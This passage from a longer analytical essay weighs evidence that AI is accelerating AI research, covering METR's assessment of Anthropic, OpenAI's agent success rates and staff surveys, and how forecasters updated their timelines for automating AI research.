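With an even spread, the models improve by the same amount each year. With a bell curve, very hard tasks are rare and far apart, so getting from 70% to 90% takes a larger gain in ability than getting from 50% to 70%. The test results are the same in both columns, so they can't be used to tell which spread is right. METR's real model is more complicated, but it has the same problem.

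The estimate also depends on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the first is right, 1.9x is too high, because part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. The second casts less doubt on 1.9x, because other companies' scores would then be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Brinsa raises a related concern that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

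METR's overall judgement drew on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The team said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. That wide range summarises the evidence better than the interval around 1.9x.

The restriction to "well-specified" tasks also matters. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. A company can train models much more easily on tasks that a computer can grade than on tasks that need an expert's opinion. The pace of progress on computer-graded tasks could therefore double while the pace on open-ended research, the kind that Kirgis and colleagues tested, stayed the same.

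### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring more people, buying more chips, or finding a good idea that happens to work that year. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR had no comparison group and no formula for separating the effect of AI from that of hiring, so its staff weighed the interviews, the internal data and the timing, and picked a number they called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

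If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration to 1.9x, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7x. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, AI alone raised it to about 1.3x. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But the 1.9x is a single rate for the whole period since October 2025, so a share that holds only for the end of the period can't be applied directly to it.

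The interviews do suggest a believable mechanism. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. That would let researchers partly replace careful choice of experiments with more coding. Staff described AI mainly as an assistant, though they saw early signs of it working more autonomously in some parts of model training.

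### The Slack polls

In October polls conducted by emoji vote on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported average gains of about 12x with the most capable internal model. The Indian Express describes this as double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR gives the polls little weight. Self-reports are unreliable, and people who enjoy a tool may be more likely to vote. A few very high multiples can also pull up the average. Most importantly, the polls were about individual productivity, and an engineer who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for training runs, so research speeds up by less than that.

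Redwood Research's rough formula implies that if everyone at Anthropic really did all of their work 12 times as fast, with the same computing power, AI research would go only about 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about 2.9 times as fast.

The formula can also be solved for labour speed. An overall pace of 1.7x from AI would require a labour speed of just under 4x, or about 3x to 11x across the exponents that Redwood Research considers plausible. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x, based on merged code, is a little below this range. The calculation assumes that the AECI tracks the kind of progress Redwood Research had in mind, and it carries over all the uncertainty in METR's 1.9x and 80% figures. It shows that the pace METR measured doesn't depend on believing the polls, but it can't confirm any particular figure.

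### Evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether a company making it is protecting sensitive details or hiding unflattering ones.

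METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were quite unsure how to combine them. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that this evidence is stronger than what it could publish, which goes further than METR's own description. The redactions are a reason to give METR's conclusion less weight than a fully documented one, but they are little help in judging whether the true figure is above or below 2x.

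METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. However, it said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so the best-informed outside opinion on whether computing power will soon limit research is also the hardest to check.

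### Anthropic's own estimates

Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had become less confident of this estimate because models were beginning to do too well on its most concrete tests for the scores to show further improvement.

The private version of that report, which METR read, was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2x, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold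 for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz recalls an estimate of at least 1.5x in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in one for a Haiku model, before METR estimated 1.9x with the newest internal models included. The three estimates appear to come from the same index and largely the same models, so they aren't independent, and any fault in the scale or in the early scores would affect them all.

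They also measure something slightly different from the August report. The index compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while the report compared the present pace with what it would be now without AI. AI's contribution is larger than the index suggests if progress without AI would have slowed since 2025 because good ideas are getting harder to find, but smaller if new staff would have sped up progress anyway. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish within weeks its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, along with where it stood against its safety policy.

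### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's evidence is entirely self-reported, but it covers parts of the research process that a capability index misses. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to a September report. According to the new report, OpenAI's agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

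A rise of this size can turn a tool that saves little or no time into one that clearly saves time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work together take 35 minutes. The researcher does something else while the agent runs, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes the researcher 174 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.04x. At 46%, it takes 132 minutes, a speedup of 1.36x. The 35-minute figure is invented. A researcher who can tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail at would save more time.

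The results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) and ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Its rows overlap because they include both broad categories and specific tasks.

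| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

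The lowest figure is for the large shared systems that most resemble the codebases in METR's 2025 trial. Agents seem to have had trouble with that kind of code in both cases, though the low rate could also mean that researchers gave them harder tasks in the shared systems.

OpenAI warns that part of the overall improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. At the success rates in the table, if a fifth of the delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for serving models, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to three-fifths, the rate would rise to 57% without agents getting better at either kind of task. Researchers could also have started to delegate harder work as the models improved, as OpenAI believed in September, in which case the reported rise would understate the agents' improvement.

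In at least the September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI system also did the grading, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If agents failed more often in those sessions than in others, the published success rates are too high. The report also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks weren't unaided successes, but they may still have saved the researcher time.

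### More agents, more experiments

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rate. In October the median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. Each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. But these figures measure inputs. Someone who starts four agents on the same problem and keeps one answer uses four times as many agent hours for one result.

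Some of the September figures measure something closer to output. OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have allowed more experiments even without help from AI. Fewer researchers were also asking colleagues for technical support, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This is modest but fairly convincing evidence that agents had taken over some work that people used to do.

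The ideas still came mostly from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all their ideas to people. These answers may understate the agents' role, because people like to take credit for ideas, but they are consistent with the rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

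### What OpenAI's staff would give up

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organization what they would sacrifice for three months to keep their access to the best coding agents. According to ixbt.com, the median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

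Asking people what they would give up to keep their AI agents is better than asking how much faster the agents make them, because they have to compare AI with something whose value the team already knows. Redwood Research's formula can turn the answers into a rough speedup. Losing 30% of the computing power multiplies research speed by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85, so someone who would only barely accept that loss to keep the agents must think they speed research up by about 1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.17x. For a loss of 40% of the staff, the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.6^0.55, or 1.32x. This second figure is slightly too high, because losing colleagues does less harm than having everyone slow down.

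Both results are far below the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. The sacrifice was hypothetical and the exponents are guesses, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. A team might also refuse to give up more than 40% of its people for reasons unrelated to speed. But the comparison suggests that the same enthusiasm can lead to an estimate of 12x or 1.2x, depending on what survey respondents compare.

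### No doubling on OpenAI's index

OpenAI also tracks its best models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to ixbt.com, their scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of these rates is 1.17, well below 2, but it is only a rough measure of acceleration because Epoch's figure covers the whole industry and overlaps with the later period.

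An average could hide a doubling in the rate of improvement only if the doubling was recent. If OpenAI's models had gained 14 points a year before the change and 28 afterwards, an average of 16.4 points a year over about 15 months would mean the change came less than three months before the end of that period. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning in the summer for safety reasons, which could have delayed any gains from faster research.

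Alternatively, Anthropic may really have accelerated more. Its old trend of 13.6 points a year multiplied by 1.9 is about 26 points a year, ten more than OpenAI's rate. This comparison is rough because the two companies use different versions of the index, but a difference that large should show up in public tests within a year if Anthropic releases its models. If it doesn't, the 1.9x more likely reflects, in part, a low starting point. METR's estimate of 1.4x with all developers included is already some evidence for that explanation.

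In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that data from real work at OpenAI and Google show much weaker abilities. He finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's time horizons would predict.

He is right that a success rate just under one half on tasks of two to four hours is unimpressive compared with forecasts of year-long tasks. His evidence about the rate of growth is weaker, because the measured task length can stay almost flat while agents improve if researchers keep giving better agents harder and vaguer work. He also mostly leaves Anthropic out of his argument because it has released less detailed data, but METR found the acceleration at Anthropic.

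Measurement is becoming harder because models do too well on many of the tests with clear answers, and experts need a long time to judge the work that models still fail at. Naam credits METR with trying to make its benchmarks more like real work. A fixed task with a score that can keep rising, like the fine-tuning script, avoids part of the problem because a better model can always reach the same score sooner, but such a task doesn't test whether a model can choose a good research question.

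### The 2025 trial in this light

None of these results contradicts the 19% slowdown, because they measure different things. The Anthropic assessment measured how quickly a company's models improved, and OpenAI counted how often agents finished a task without help. A company's models can improve faster while an expert using an agent works more slowly on a mature codebase.

The trial ran in early 2025, within the period that METR later used as Anthropic's normal pace. If tools of that time gave skilled engineers little or no help, it makes sense that the acceleration shows up afterwards. METR's second trial, in late 2025, found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI, which probably underestimates the time saved. METR thinks Anthropic was speeding up in those same months largely for reasons other than AI.

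The pilot with Fable 5 shows that the better model can save a lot of time compared with an older one, and METR's assessment indicates that a real acceleration at Anthropic is likely. But any estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research still depends on somebody's judgement, such as METR's 80% or a researcher's emoji.

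## What the trials imply for forecasts

For a forecaster who accepts METR's 2025 result, it is strong evidence against the claim that AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, but weak evidence against the claim that AI's contribution was growing fast. Whether it counts against a prediction that AI will automate research by a particular year depends on how the forecaster reasons from present conditions to that date.

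### The level, the trend and the date

METR tested some of the best models of early 2025 on coding, the activity that AI was expected to speed up first. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that AI was then making a laboratory's coding 1.25 times as fast, and a 50% chance that it made no difference. METR's result should cut the probability of a speedup to almost zero if its developers are a good guide to that laboratory's engineers, and leave it at 50% if they are no guide at all. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that they are a good guide should therefore end up at about 12%.

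In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said it had made a similar change, lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping software research at the start of the *AI 2027* scenario. It counted this as one way in which reality is behind the scenario, but did not say whether METR's trial was the reason.

A single trial measures AI's effect on productivity at one time, not how fast that effect is changing. The coding speed of 0.84x in spring 2025 is compatible with no improvement for ten years or a large gain by the following spring. METR's second trial found 1.22x for returning developers and 1.04x for new ones, so the two trials together are weak evidence that AI's contribution was growing. Their samples differ too much to estimate a growth rate.

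### Extending a trend in coding uplift

The forecasts with the most direct use for a productivity trial extend a trend in coding uplift, here the speedup factor for a company's software engineers. The simplest version comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift of interest and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

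months = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. Going from 2x to 20x takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in the spring of 2028. The table keeps his doubling time and varies the starting point.

| Uplift today | Months until 2x | Months until 20x |
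|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 21 |
| 1.25x | 10 | 31 |
| 1.1x | 17 | 38 |
| 1.04x | 23 | 44 |
| 0.84x | no date | no date |

The method doubles the uplift minus one every five months. At 0.84x, that quantity is −0.16, so doubling it gives an uplift of 0.68x after five months, 0.36x after ten, and a meaningless negative speed after fifteen. The method cannot represent a tool that slows people down at first and helps them later, which is probably what happened to METR's developers. The lack of a date for automation is therefore a limitation of the formula, not a prediction that automation will never come.

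If the present speedup is above 1x, the forecast depends less on its size than on how fast the gain over 1x doubles. Halving the present gain delays the forecast by one doubling, or five months. Changing the doubling time scales the whole wait, so going from 2x to 20x takes 15 months if the gain doubles every 3.5 months and 34 months if it doubles every eight.

The doubling time rests mostly on self-reports. Anthropic's staff reported a median speedup of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and an average of 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain over working without AI therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys also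 differed in that the first covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

The group accepts that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. That is true if employees always overstate the *gain* by the same factor. If they really gained half of what they reported, the gain still rose twelvefold. But overstating their *speed* by a constant factor would affect the doubling time. Dividing both figures by the 1.49 from METR's 2025 trial gives 0.84x and 2.7x, and a gain that starts below zero has no doubling time. The perception gap is therefore a bigger problem for this forecast than the slowdown, because it makes the growth rate uncertain as well as the starting point.

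When there is a good estimate of current uplift, a lower past result can bring the forecast date forward because it implies faster growth. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure of 2x for August 2026 is right. If uplift was 1.25x in March 2025, the gain above 1x doubled every 8.5 months, and at that pace uplift would reach 20x 36 months after August 2026. If uplift was only 1.05x in March 2025, the gain doubled about every four months, and uplift would reach 20x in 17 months. A sceptic who cites the 2025 trial against this kind of forecast therefore also has to dispute the later estimates of uplift.

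The 20x threshold is a judgement too. The group's full model puts it at 32x, which adds less than four months. A commenter on the post made the more basic objection that no speedup of human coders, however large, shows that AI can work without them. He thought direct evidence of independent work should count for much more. This seems right for the last part of the forecast, where the remaining human contribution is small but may be hard to remove.

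### Forecasts that need no uplift figure

A forecast based on time horizons uses the length of task a model can complete instead of uplift. In early 2025, the 50% horizon was about one hour. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or 30 months at one every four months. The 19% slowdown could be correct without changing the forecast date, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a tool saves its user time.

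The trial can still matter indirectly, as a reason to doubt that long test tasks resemble real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* raised this doubt in spring 2025, before the trial came out. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, the longer tasks used to measure the time horizon averaged 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models may be worse at messy work and may also improve at it more slowly.

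If messy research requires a horizon four times as long, that adds two doublings to the wait, or eight months if horizons double every four months. If horizons on messy work instead take twice as long to double, the whole remaining wait doubles. METR's 2025 trial is some evidence that models were worse at messy work that spring, but it provides no evidence about how fast they were improving.

Forecasters who relied on time horizons moved their forecasts earlier even while the trials remained inconclusive. In April 2026, two months after METR reported the problems with its second trial, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar move, made mainly because several new models had exceeded the author's expectations, horizons had doubled roughly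 every 3.5 months in 2025, and agents had completed some very large software tasks whose results were easy to check.

By August the AI Futures Project had a third forecasting method, based on revenue. The leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the group guessed how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder and extended the curve. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

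### A Bayesian update with illustrative numbers

Bayes' rule can combine the trial with later evidence. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here, "near" means that AI automates research by 2030, "far" means that it takes longer, and the two start at even odds.

Suppose a trial in early 2025 was twice as likely to find a slowdown if automation was far off (60%) as if it was near (30%). Suppose also that later evidence of acceleration is three times as likely if automation is near.

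| | Odds, near to far | Probability of near |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After the slowdown | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| After evidence of acceleration | 3 to 2 | 60% |

These numbers are invented, and the ratio of 2 for the trial is probably too high. Even if AI does automate research in 2029, the tools of early 2025 could easily have been too unreliable to help an expert maintainer. *AI 2027*, in which automation arrives sooner, describes the agents of mid-2025 as unreliable. With a ratio of 1.2, the slowdown lowers the probability only to 45%, and the later evidence raises it to 71%.

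The order of the evidence does not affect the final probability, but overlap between sources does. Multiplying the odds by three for METR's 1.9x and by three again for the 1.7x in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card would give 82%, but it would count much of the evidence twice.

### How forecasters used the trials

Few forecasters publicly changed their dates because of the 2025 result. Gary Marcus did not apply the result to the automation of research, and Steve Newman thought feedback loops might be further away but gave no new date for them.

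The trial's clearest effect on forecasts was to cast doubt on self-reported productivity gains. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether AI's help to researchers could explain the sudden jump in scores with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had reported a 4x gain in productivity, but Todd doubted it, partly because developers in METR's trial had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cited Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who estimated the true gain at about 1.6x.

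The discount made a large difference. Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power. In the AI Futures Project's default model, a speed-up of that size still comes about two years before takeoff, the period of very rapid progress that follows automation. Todd thought an unusually large training run or chance was more likely to have caused the jump than a feedback loop, though he could not rule one out.

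Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare them with other companies' scores. Mythos Preview looked roughly on trend on that scale, while on Anthropic's own scale it represented about six months of progress in two months. As a reader pointed out to Todd, both charts use the same Anthropic scores, so the apparent acceleration depended on the choice of scale and comparison models.

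Forecasters used the February 2026 update directly, despite METR's warnings about it. Kokotajlo treated its 1.04x as something like a lower bound on current uplift, because METR thought the missing developers and tasks had biased the result downwards. He set his median at 2x after also considering Anthropic's survey and a private estimate of 1.7x from Greenblatt. Greenblatt's estimate covers all research labour, so it is probably lower than the figure for coding alone. The choice between 1.04x and 2x makes a difference of 23 months in the simple uplift model, so a more precise second trial could have moved this forecast by more than a year.

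### After the assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic changed published forecasts much more than either trial did. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress about 1.7x, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

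The group now forecasts when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Everyone in the group expected this in 2027, which for Eli Lifland was about three years earlier than his previous median of around 2030. They arrived at their dates in several different ways.

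| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x | February 2027 |

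None of these methods uses a productivity trial as its main input. The two dates in the fourth row show that a low estimate of past uplift can lead to an earlier forecast date. The group's forecast is December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are accurate, but July if AI provided no meaningful automation a year earlier and the whole speedup has come since.

The February 2027 date depends on METR's estimate being right, which is far from certain, and a result this surprising is itself some reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose there was a 4% chance beforehand that AI's true contribution was at least 1.7x, and that METR would have reported a rough doubling 60% of the time if the contribution was that large and 10% of the time if it was smaller. The report would then raise the 4% to only 20%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence and reasons to think their model had been wrong, so a higher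 figure could be justified.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning resembles Redwood Research's formula, with experiments and labour weighted equally, and implies that researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

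Cotra's 10x estimate is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls, which she finds striking. The match is weak support for either figure. METR gives the polls little weight, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10x. She also describes her headline conclusion, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, as a naive extrapolation.

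Mowshowitz made only a minor update, because he thought the companies' earlier statements already pointed to this result. He was surprised that so many people had not expected it, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

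Since August, the AI Futures Project has also based its dates on the assumption that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If a laboratory stops training for several months over safety concerns, as OpenAI did with some of its work in 2026, a missed date would not necessarily show that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

### The case for longer timelines

By late 2026 the best argument for longer timelines began with the narrowness of the evidence for acceleration, and no longer depended on the claim that AI slows programmers down. METR found a doubling at one company, on an index of well-specified tasks, and could not publish most of the evidence it considered most informative. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". According to Infobae, METR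 acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

OpenAI's index, by contrast, shows only a small acceleration, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The company had warned in September that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from matching the growth in code and experiments. Naam's data from real work suggest the same.

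The remaining human work may also be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to ixbt.com. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If these skills improve slowly, easier coding will bring less and less benefit. Mother Jones also points out that recent progress came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue.

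In METR's 2025 trial, models that did well on hour-long test tasks did not save experts time on real ones. This supports the case against near-term automation of AI research by showing that test scores have overstated models' usefulness in real work once before.

One reply is that automating AI research at a single company would be enough. If Anthropic's acceleration is real, slower progress at OpenAI lowers the industry average but does little to delay the first automated researcher. However, the slower progress elsewhere is also a reason to suspect that METR's starting point for Anthropic was too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

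A better reply accepts that progress may not have accelerated. In the spring, when he thought it was too early to tell, Todd still expected existing trends to lead to something like artificial general intelligence, and an intelligence explosion, within three to four years, or by 2029 or 2030. By November, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, he was extrapolating Anthropic's automation data to near full automation by the end of 2027. Showing that the pace of progress has not doubled is therefore an argument against the 2027 forecast, but not against the forecast for the end of the decade.

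Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues that AI's unreliable judgement already reduces how much it helps engineers, so a trend in uplift should already include this effect. But he concedes that if judgement improves more slowly than technical skill, it could become the main constraint on automation and slow the trend. Partly for reasons like this, he lowered his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

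The disagreement depends on whether progress on work that a computer can score carries over to choosing research questions and interpreting messy results. OpenAI's staff cannot settle it either. One pretraining researcher there was confident of being better than AI at spotting good ideas, but not at all confident that this would last. On present evidence, the sceptics have a good case against treating 2027 as the most likely date for automating AI research, and a considerably weaker case against 2030.

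### What a speedup in 2025 would have meant

If a slowdown lowers the probability of near automation, the absence of one must raise it. In the Bayesian example, the chance of no slowdown was 70% if automation was near and 40% if it was far, so finding no slowdown would have raised the probability of near automation from 50% to 64%. Someone who would have dismissed a speedup as irrelevant to AI research cannot consistently treat the slowdown as important evidence.

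The economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, a 1.64x speedup for experts working on their own code under strict review. That result would have pointed fairly clearly in the other direction. It would have been strong evidence that AI was already helping with the kind of work where it is hardest to help, and it would have made AI companies' self-reports much more believable. Under the uplift method, a 1.64x speedup in spring 2025 with a five-month doubling time leads to 20x in spring 2027.

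A trial that found a 1.64x coding speedup would not have shown that research was already much faster. If coding is half of the work, that speedup makes overall AI progress only about 8% faster by Redwood Research's rough formula.

Some other findings would have been more useful for forecasting replacement. When METR ran agents alone on open-source tasks, the agents usually left work for a person to finish. If maintainers had been willing to merge most of the agents' code unchanged, that would have been evidence for near-term automation, even if the developers in the trial had still been 19% slower with AI.
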